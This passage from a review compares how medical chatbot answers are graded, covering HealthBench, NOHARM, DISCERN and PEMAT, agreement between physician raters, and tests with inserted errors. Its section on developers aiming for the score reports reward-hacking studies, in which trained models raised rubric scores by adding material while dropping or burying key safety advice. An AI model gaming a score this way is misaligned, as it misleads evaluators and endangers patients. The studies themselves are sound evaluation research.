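OpenAI also released 60,896 individual judgements by physicians, which Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judgements come from 186 physicians and cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. Each case usually had two physicians judging it, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

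Physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they marked 77% of cases "met", so they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for chance, the agreement calculated from these two figures is about 0.37 by kappa and 0.65 by AC1. When one physician judged that an answer did not meet a criterion, a second agreed only about half the time.

Differences in leniency between physicians explain little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to the particular case and random error. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but on only about 13% of other cases, including those with real medical uncertainty. More detailed conversations might therefore improve agreement. Disagreement was also fairly high for emergency referrals (25.8%),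 where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

OpenAI measured its model grader, GPT-4.1, with a statistic called macro F1. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians share, and recall is the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader matches. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". A grader that marked 77% of cases "met" at random would score 0.50, and a perfect one would score 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for another grader, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for physicians. These graders agree with physicians about as well as another physician would, which is a modest standard when physicians disagree this much.

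All 60,896 judgements concern 34 criteria shared by many conversations, but most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one. Hisada and colleagues studied these single-conversation criteria. They adapted 79 patients' conversations for Japan and had two physicians independently grade one answer to each. Agreement between the physicians had a kappa of 0.51 over 911 judgements. The best model grader had a kappa of 0.70, but it was compared with verdicts that a further review had corrected, which are easier to match than a single physician's.

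The same grader did not always repeat its verdicts. When it graded identical answers again on 183 unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed.

### What happens when the grader changes

Inspect Evals used GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, as the grader and compared the results with OpenAI's published scores. HealthBench Hard is a subset of HealthBench made up of 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Model tested | Test | OpenAI's score | Score with GPT-4o-mini as grader |
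|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Full | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | Full | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| o3 | Full | 0.60 | 0.51 (250 conversations) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hard | 0.02 | 0.21 (250 conversations) |

Low scores rose and the high score fell, as one would expect from a grader that makes more random mistakes. The small samples may explain part of the change, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 0.02 to 0.21. Inspect Evals had found no significant difference between GPT-4o-mini and two other graders when it tested them against the physicians' judgements. Two graders can therefore seem equally good in validation and still give a model different scores, although Inspect Evals did not compare those three on full scores.

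The gap between graders also varies with the type of criterion. *MeditronFO* describes a grader that scored one OpenAI model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI did on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only the 34 shared criteria, but higher on the full HealthBench and HealthBench Hard, so no single correction could make the two sets of scores comparable. Because of this scoring drift, *MeditronFO* proposes comparing models only under the same grader.

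### Whether the criteria detect dangerous errors

Draelos and colleagues object that HealthBench penalises only the unsafe statements that physicians thought to write down for each question, when there are endless ways to give bad advice. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters using answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 HealthBench questions. They had another model insert one medical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, into a copy of each answer, then graded both versions with the same criteria.

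Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet both versions most often received the same score on HealthBench.

Farrow and colleagues give each comparison one point if the original scores higher and half a point for a tie, then average the points. A rubric that always scored the original higher would average 1, and one that could not distinguish the versions would average 0.5. HealthBench averaged 0.599, which means the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the altered version did.

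The criteria worked best when they named the specific fact the error had altered. For example, they often covered advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care. Wrong doses and incorrect numerical thresholds were among the errors they detected least, although the clinicians agreed strongly that these could change treatment. The overall pattern was the same with other graders.

Adding criteria for known types of error helped in some cases. With a criterion about invented evidence, the grader caught 90.6% of the fabrications, but it also flagged real studies, especially ones published after its training. Checking each claim against web searches found about 78% of the errors in pairs of answers with tied scores. That method also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody had checked how many of those claims were wrong.

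### Faults in the criteria themselves

Physicians' criteria can be wrong too. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted 8 points for useful first-aid instructions. Another rubric gave 7 points for advice to stop a medicine and deducted 10 for the same advice.

Other criteria were correct only in one country. In a case about chest pain, taken from a Brazilian conversation, the translated rubric gave 9 points for Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers in Japanese met that criterion, but 48 did once it was changed to Japan's number, 119. The score for one unchanged answer rose from 0.51 to 0.84. The ranking of 18 models, though, stayed much the same after the whole test was adapted, so many answers can be graded wrongly even when the ranking is stable.

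*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason why one criterion carries more weight than another, and for having no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on real treatment outcomes in medical AI, offers some reassurance about a later version, HealthBench Professional. A language model, with manual checks, found guideline support for 881 of the benchmark's 985 clinical criteria. Guidelines contradicted 28 and did not cover 67. For the remaining nine, they acknowledged a lack of evidence or consensus.

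HealthBench's criteria also seem to reward thoroughness, which is another reason not to read its scores as a measure of safety. According to Inspect Evals, physicians writing answers without AI scored only 0.13, while those who could use OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48. The unaided physicians probably scored low because their answers were brief, not because most of their advice was dangerous. In *WHBench*, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while the models' answers typically ran to 200 to 500.

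Researchers could come closer to measuring harm by counting the large penalties separately. Hisada and colleagues did this for criteria worth −8 to −10 points. The leading commercial models triggered 34 to 42 of these penalties across the test, and smaller models triggered 74 to 95.

### Successors and published scores

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as testing answers to clinicians, not patients, on 525 cases. Three or more physicians checked every example over three rounds of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide deck about the benchmark. That is more review than most rubrics get, but the benchmark has only about two criteria per case, and Farrow and colleagues found that its scores separated original answers from altered ones hardly better than chance.

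The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access, the result OpenAI emphasised at the launch. Given Farrow's findings, that result shows that GPT-5.4 met more of the chosen criteria, but not that it made fewer dangerous mistakes.

Developers can also choose which version of a test to emphasise. OpenAI published three HealthBench results for gpt-oss-120b, one of its open models: 57.6% on the full test, 30.0% on Hard and 90.0% on Consensus. The high Consensus score is less reassuring than it looks because that test has a ceiling effect. Six of the seven models in OpenAI's chart scored between 88.7% and 92.8% on Consensus, but between 32.0% and 59.8% on the full test.

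OpenAI deserves credit for publishing HealthBench's criteria and the physicians' judgements, because outsiders could not otherwise have found the reversed points or measured the disagreement between physicians.

Other new tests vary in how much checking they have had:

- *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses criteria written by a model. Two physicians reviewed a sample and agreed closely on whether the criteria were valid (AC1 of 0.89). They approved nearly everything, though, which tends to push AC1 up.
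- *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) has 184 criteria written by clinicians for five tasks. One expert graded each criterion, so there is no kappa yet.
- *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) is still waiting for physicians to validate its grading, and its criteria are the author's own drafts.

### Rating every possible action

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, put the expert judgement before the chatbot's answer. Their benchmark, NOHARM, uses 100 cases based on real written consultations at Stanford, in which a doctor asked a specialist for advice about a patient. They built and applied the rubric in four steps:

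1. Eight language models suggested appropriate and inappropriate actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Merging similar suggestions reduced 17,278 of them to 4,249.
2. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9 for whether its benefits outweighed its harms.
3. For each answer, a model grader listed the recommended actions and matched them to the rated ones.
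4. A second model reviewed the matches, and the ratings then determined the score.

The same scale covers harm from bad advice and harm from leaving something out:

| Experts' rating | Error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild |
| 4–6 | None (experts uncertain or divided) | – |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild |
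| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise it drops to the next level down.

The main score is an F1 in which mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Precision falls when an answer recommends harmful actions, and recall falls when it omits useful ones. Suppose a patient has a bladder infection, and the experts give 9 to an antibiotic (weight 24), 8 to a urine test (weight 8), 7 to advice on when to come back (weight 1), and 3 to a scan (weight 1). An answer that recommends everything except the antibiotic has a precision of 9 ÷ 10 and a recall of 9 ÷ 33, for an F1 of 0.42. An answer that recommends everything except the advice has a precision and recall of 32 ÷ 33, for an F1 of 0.97. Both answers omit one useful action and include the unnecessary scan,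 but omitting the antibiotic lowers the score far more.

Among 20 recent language models and four clinical search tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Few harm scales provide this useful baseline.

### How well NOHARM has held up

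Wu and colleagues report that the physicians' ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions were concordant 95.5% of the time, meaning that the three ratings were no more than 2 points apart. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, although they describe mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure is good evidence that physicians agree on whether to do something, but weaker evidence that they agree on how much harm an error would do. Agreement was 84% under a stricter definition, which required the ratings to be identical or only one rater to differ, by a single point.

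Matching answers to the list was also reliable. On 1,410 labels, weighted kappa was 0.804 between the model grader and physicians, and 0.784 between physicians. Matching is easier than judging harm because the specialists have already decided, for example, how dangerous a missing antibiotic is.

The team also checked its scoring choices. The ranking of models barely changed when the team penalised long answers or left out whole categories of action, such as counselling. But the team chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 because they kept the ranking stable, not because anyone had shown that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

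Like HealthBench, NOHARM can miss harmful advice that isn't on its list. It should miss less, because it rates an average of 42 actions per case compared with HealthBench's 11 criteria, but its precision score covers only recommendations that match the list. A dangerous suggestion that none of the eight models had produced could go unpenalized. An answer with the right drug but a different dose gets half credit, so a serious dosing error might earn points unless the list includes it.

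The grader can also be too harsh, because it often counts an action as missing when the answer implies but does not state it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such an omission would do harm only if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan. They advise against reading the percentages as rates of real injuries.

### One physician for each answer

The study by Draelos and colleagues is closer to what patients do. In late 2024, the researchers asked the public versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 222 short questions, such as how to treat a child's constipation. Fifteen physicians marked the answers "acceptable" or "problematic" without knowing which chatbot had written them. An acceptable answer had to match what a board-certified physician would write. For problematic answers, the physicians also chose from a list of faults, including "unsafe", defined as advice that could harm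 a patient who acted on it.

Physicians found 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. GPT-4o gave slightly more unsafe answers than Llama (30 and 29), even though it had far fewer problematic answers overall. Claude gave 11. The unsafe advice included giving water to young babies, which can kill them, and using tweezers to remove playdough from a child's ear.

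These examples are more informative than a score because a reader can see what the physician objected to. But the "unsafe" label has no degrees, so advice that could kill a baby counts the same as advice that could irritate an eye. The physicians separately labeled between 18% and 22% of each chatbot's answers as missing information, and an answer could get that label without being marked unsafe. Since omissions caused most of the severe errors in NOHARM, the rates of 5% to 13.5% may leave out some of the harm that would be counted in NOHARM.

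The biggest weakness is that only one physician rated each answer. Draelos and colleagues chose to cover more questions instead of repeating ratings, so the study cannot show whether a second physician would have flagged the same 30 GPT-4o answers. The comparison between chatbots is sounder because the same physician rated all four answers to a question, so a strict rater would have been strict with all of them.

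### The tests that DISCERN and PEMAT went through

Agreement between raters is the easiest test to compare across old and new instruments, though the raters were judging different things:

| Instrument or study | What raters judged | Kappa between raters |
|---|---|---|
| DISCERN, expert panel | Overall quality of a leaflet | 0.53 (weighted) |
| PEMAT | Whether a leaflet or video satisfied each item | 0.57 |
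| HealthBench, shared criteria | Whether an answer met the criterion | about 0.37 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Whether an answer met criteria for that conversation | 0.51 |
| Wu and colleagues | Whether an answer included a listed action | 0.78 (weighted) |
| Draelos and colleagues | Whether an answer was unsafe | not measured |

Criteria written for a single conversation did about as well as DISCERN and PEMAT. HealthBench's lower figure comes from a much larger test, with 186 physicians rather than a small group that had worked together. Some general harm scales have less evidence behind them than any of these. A safety rating by one or two doctors, with no agreement reported, is weaker than a DISCERN score from trained raters.

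Farrow's inserted errors are a tougher test of construct validity than most leaflet instruments were put through, because the altered answer is known to be worse, whereas someone comparing two websites has to guess which is worse. HealthBench did badly on this test. The same method would suit NOHARM, where it could show how often the grader misses a dangerous dose or an unlisted treatment.

PEMAT's developers also tested their scores on members of the public. The closest equivalent for these harm rubrics is a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, in which 101 physicians wrote plans for NOHARM cases. Those with access to AI scored higher than those without it. Because the outcome was the NOHARM score itself, the study shows that AI helped physicians write plans that score well on the rubric, but it doesn't show that the rubric predicts what happens to patients. Patients might ignore unsafe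 advice, or go to hospital even though the chatbot didn't suggest it. To measure how answers affect patients' decisions, researchers would have to give people answers with different harm scores and record what they decide to do, using invented symptoms so that nobody gets hurt.

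## What does each kind of grading catch that the other misses?

A harm check can catch one dangerous sentence in an otherwise thorough answer, while an instrument such as DISCERN can catch a safe answer that gives patients too little information to choose between treatments. Several recent studies graded the same chatbot answers both ways, and the results only partly matched.

### Studies that graded the same answers both ways

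In *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling*, researchers asked five chatbots 42 questions in May 2026. A nursing specialist and two orthopaedic doctors rated the 210 answers for accuracy and scored them with DISCERN, EQIP, the JAMA benchmarks and the GQS. They also marked each answer safe or unsafe, counting as unsafe any that gave harmful advice, delayed care for a warning sign or failed to recommend a professional assessment when the patient needed one.

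| Chatbot | Unsafe answers (of 42) | Mean accuracy (1–5) | Median DISCERN | Median EQIP | Median GQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 1 | 4.37 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 5.00 |
| Gemini | 2 | 4.39 | 61.3 | 71.7 | 5.00 |
| Copilot | 2 | 4.33 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 4.85 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 4.50 | 60.7 | 70.0 | 5.00 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | 4.31 | 59.3 | 70.0 | 5.00 |

Doubao came first on both safety and DISCERN. Copilot tied for second on safety but came last on DISCERN, EQIP and the GQS. DeepSeek had the highest accuracy rating but tied for the highest number of unsafe answers. Every chatbot had a median JAMA score of 2. The rank correlation between DISCERN and safety works out at 0.53, but five chatbots and 11 unsafe answers are too few to conclude much from it.

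The unsafe answers are more informative than the ranking. All 11 came from three questions, and every chatbot failed the one about getting in and out of bed. They gave a general "good leg first" rule but said too little about supervision or how much weight the patient could put on the other leg. Comparing chatbots could not have revealed this problem, because they all shared it. The median DISCERN scores could not have revealed it either, because even if ChatGPT's three unsafe answers had all scored the minimum of 16, its median over 42 answers would hardly have changed.

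The two kinds of grading agreed better on diabetic kidney disease. Yu and colleagues found that ChatGPT had the highest median DISCERN score (57.5) and the fewest unsafe answers (3 of 42), while Doubao had the lowest score (42.6) and the most unsafe answers (7). The rank correlation between the two gradings across the six chatbots is 0.90. But the same five clinicians gave both kinds of rating, and the difference in safety between chatbots could easily be due to chance (p = 0.726). The errors could be serious. One Doubao answer set fluid limits as low as 600 ml a day without asking about swelling, heart failure or dialysis.

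The mismatch between DISCERN scores and clinicians' safety judgments is clearest in a study of mouth ulcers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, reported median DISCERN scores from 64.5 to 65.5, all "excellent" in the usual bands. Yet five dental clinicians judged 16 of the 150 answers potentially unsafe or misleading, for reasons such as false reassurance about cancer. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, on vitamin D deficiency in children, reports a similar rate.

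| Topic | Unsafe answers | Kappa for safety | Median DISCERN, lowest to highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | 11 of 210 (5.2%) | 0.86 | 57.7–61.7 |
| Diabetic kidney disease | 30 of 252 (11.9%) | 0.85 | 42.6–57.5 |
| Mouth ulcers | 16 of 150 (10.7%) | 0.86 | 64.5–65.5 |
| Vitamin D deficiency | 20 of 220 (9.1%) | 0.84 | – |

None of these comparisons shows whether unsafe answers score lower than safe answers to the same question. Comparing those scores would be the most direct test, and the researchers already have the ratings to do it.

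The kappas are high, probably because raters in at least the first three studies practised beforehand and had reference answers. Agreement was much lower in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, where three physicians each judged the same 100 ChatGPT answers. Sixteen answers were flagged as potentially harmful, 15 of them by only one physician and the other by two. Those counts give a kappa of almost exactly 0.

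Patients in that study rated the flagged answers no less useful or empathetic than the others, but physicians rated them less useful and less correct. The flags may have been unreliable, but the result suggests that patients can't be expected to check answers for harm themselves.

### One changed sentence

The invented kidney stone answer told anyone with a fever to go to hospital straight away. Suppose the chatbot had written this instead:

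> If you have a fever, stay at home, take your temperature every morning and call your doctor if it lasts more than a week, but go to hospital straight away if you keep vomiting or cannot pass urine.

A fever can mean that infected urine is trapped behind the stone, which can kill a patient who waits. But none of DISCERN's 15 criteria, as listed in *The Use of Quality Benchmarking in Assessing Web Resources*, covers whether advice is safe to follow, so a rater who applies the handbook literally has no reason to change a mark over unsafe advice.

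A urologist would notice the mistake and could lower the overall rating and the mark for relevance, which partly concerns whether the recommendations are realistic. Even if both were 1, the strict rater's total would fall only from 45 to 40, which is still "fair". The lenient rater's total would fall from 56 to 49, or from "good" to "fair".

PEMAT scores also stay the same, because the new instruction is as clear as the old one. A generous rater might even credit the daily temperature check as a manageable step, which would raise actionability from 60% to 80%.

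The new, dangerous version fails a harm criterion that requires the answer to send a patient with a fever to hospital. But it still meets the HealthBench-style criterion invented earlier, which requires only that the answer say when to go to hospital straight away, because it mentions vomiting and being unable to pass urine.

Now consider a short reply to the same question:

> Drink water through the day and take paracetamol for the pain, following the instructions on the packet. See your doctor this week to find out how big the stone is. Go to hospital straight away if you have a fever, keep vomiting or cannot pass urine.

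This reply should keep most patients safe, but it cites no sources and does not mention uncertainty, shock waves or surgery. It gets a 1 on nine DISCERN questions, including those on risks, alternatives and what happens without treatment. The table gives each score as strict rater / lenient rater.

| | Original | Dangerous version | Short safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN total | 45 / 56 | 45 / 56 | 21 / 26 |
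| PEMAT understandability | 67% / 89% | 67% / 89% | 67% / 78% |
| PEMAT actionability | 40% / 60% | 40% / 60% | 60% / 80% |
| Sends a patient with a fever to hospital | pass | **fail** | pass |

The dangerous version scores at least 24 points higher on DISCERN than the safe reply. The safe reply still deserves its lower score, because it is short and describes treatment poorly. Someone with a large stone would learn nothing from it about the choice they face, and the harm check would not reveal that.

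In *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education*, the information about operations seemed clinically plausible but averaged only 43 to 45 on DISCERN, partly because it gave no references.

### The two kinds compared

| | Patient information instruments | Harm rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Judge whether a text is full, clear and open about its sources | Judge whether an answer could injure someone who acts on it |
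| Unit rated | A whole text | An answer or each recommendation in it |
| Clinical expertise | Not required, but can affect marks | Needed to write the criteria or judge the answers |
| Omissions | Lose marks whatever the consequences | Count if they could cause harm, though some scales miss them |
| Severe errors | No extra weight | Fail a pass/fail check, or cost more points |
| Reported reliability | ICC for one rater of 0.83–0.89 for DISCERN in the four studies above | Kappa of 0.84–0.86 in the same studies, but 0 to about 0.5 in some others |
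| Validity evidence | Some link with guideline coverage and, for PEMAT actionability, with comprehension | HealthBench missed many inserted errors; no link with real injuries tested |
| Cost | No preparation for each topic, but many items per answer | Quick to apply as one question, but experts must prepare the standard |
| Comparability across topics | Same items, which suit some questions better than others | Unsafe rates depend on which questions researchers ask |

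The two kinds of grading overlap most on omissions. *IatroBench* scores harm from omissions and harm from bad advice separately. Among six models, the lowest average for omissions (0.79) was higher than the highest average for bad advice (0.61). DISCERN also penalises omissions, but it penalises a missing date as much as a missing alternative to surgery.

Quality and safety grading require work at different stages. In the hip fracture study, each rater made 41 judgements per answer for the four quality instruments and one for the safety check. But Wu and colleagues needed 12,747 expert ratings to prepare 100 NOHARM cases, or about 127 per case. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* proposes using panels of language models because physicians' ratings are hard to scale.

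### Why totals hide dangerous errors

One DISCERN question can change the total by at most 4 points out of a range of 64. Adding a safety question would therefore make little difference to the total. A dangerous answer would lose 4 points on that question, while a list of dated links raised the kidney stone answer's strict total by 15.

Larger penalties reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the invented HealthBench-style rubric, points for advice about fluids and ibuprofen offset an 8-point penalty.

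A pass/fail check prevents this, because nothing else in the answer can make up for a fail, but the check has to stay separate from other ratings. *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* describes a five-point scale that combined clinical usefulness with safety. No answer got the lowest rating, but according to the paper, the answers could still contain safety errors, since even a wrong diagnosis could get a higher rating.

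Pass/fail checks, like the "unsafe" label that Draelos and colleagues used, don't show how serious a failure is unless raters also grade severity. When Wang and colleagues graded severity afterwards, they classed five of their 16 unsafe mouth ulcer answers as minor. The result can also depend on which guideline raters follow. One of the 16 answers failed because it told patients to wait three weeks before having an ulcer checked, and the study's limit was two weeks.

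Unsafe answers are also too rare for small studies to rank chatbots by safety. A chatbot that gave no unsafe answers to 42 questions could still give them about 7% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 430 answers from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate. They would need somewhat fewer if all the chatbots answered the same questions. DISCERN can detect differences with far fewer answers because every answer gets a score.

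### What happens when developers aim for the score

The weaknesses of summed scores matter more when developers train a model to raise them. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on summed medical rubrics. Another language model then graded its answers on HealthBench in two ways:

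| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria written for each conversation | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Shared criteria agreed by physicians | 54.1 | 26.0 |

The training had not used the shared criteria, which cover things like whether an emergency referral is clear. When given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both shared criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text.

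The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to find out what raised or lowered the summed score. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore gain points by dropping the most important advice and adding a medical term.

They then grouped the same criteria so that an answer had to meet all the criteria in a group to earn any of its points:

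points for a group = group's weight × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

Each *s* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not, so one failure cancels the whole group. Training on grouped criteria raised the score on the shared criteria to 34.9. Rewriting the groups and adding conditions that void a group, such as delaying urgent care, raised it to 36.8. Limiting answer length barely helped, with a score of 27.1.

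These results give pass/fail rules limited support. The best version recovered less than two-fifths of the loss, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of the remaining gap to the groups' scores still being added together.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal with another small model. Three leading language models compared its medical answers from before and after training. They chose the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 while factual correctness fell by 0.85.

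Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a different cause. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. In HealthBench, the split was 76% to 23%. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can most easily inflate a summed score when most of the points reward adding material.

When GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, graded the medical answers during training, the share of newly earned credits that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

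Both experiments used small models, with language models as judges, so they don't show how much this affects commercial chatbots. Neither experiment trained a model to raise its DISCERN score. But DISCERN and EQIP also add up marks mostly for what a text includes, so training a model to score well on them would probably create the same incentive.

Prompts can improve scores without any training. In the urologic cancer study, they improved DISCERN scores and reading grade but did not significantly change misinformation. *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials* suggests using better prompts to raise low marks for sources and dates. A DISCERN rater would give credit for the added sources without checking them.

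Prompting for easier text can improve understanding. *Challenges of using generative artificial intelligence for diabetes patient education* cites a study in which rewriting foot care advice from an eleventh-grade to a sixth-grade level raised the share of students who understood it unaided from under 20% to over 60%. But it warns that too much simplification can remove important details.

Will, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models*, asked three models to simplify existing patient materials without losing accuracy. The texts became easier to read, but Yu and colleagues point out that some rewrites introduced inaccuracies. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions*, asking for a seventh-grade level did not significantly change accuracy or completeness scores for information on rare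 eye conditions, but the experts often noted that the simpler versions left out long-term monitoring. Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, also list faithfulness to the original among continuing concerns.

Prompts can also improve safety results. The hip fracture researchers told the chatbots to give safe guidance and explain warning signs, so the unsafe rate of 5.2% may underestimate the rate for patients who ask in their own words.

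### Using both, and the objection

Combining the two kinds of grading helps because each catches a failure the other can miss. A harm check would reject the dangerous kidney stone answer, and DISCERN would show that the short, safe answer leaves out the patient's options. Using both also makes it harder to improve the results just by adding text, because extra detail cannot make up for a failed harm check.

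The objection to a longer battery of tests is that it adds more weak measurements, and more scores mean more chances of a false finding. The hip fracture study ran 12 overall comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests, although it called them exploratory. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 46%. The outcomes are related, so the true figure is probably lower.

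Grading with many instruments also lets a company or a critic quote whichever result they prefer. In *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, ChatGPT's answers about a hormone disorder were "poor" on DISCERN and "good" on EQIP. Their median scores were 4 out of 5 on the GQS and 0 out of 4 on the JAMA benchmarks.

This objection is stronger against adding another quality instrument than against adding a harm check. DISCERN, EQIP and the JAMA benchmarks overlap heavily on sources and dates, so another rating of whether an answer has references adds little. A harm check adds one judgement per answer, on something none of the other 41 items covers directly. Researchers who want to limit the number of measurements could drop the JAMA benchmarks to make room for it.
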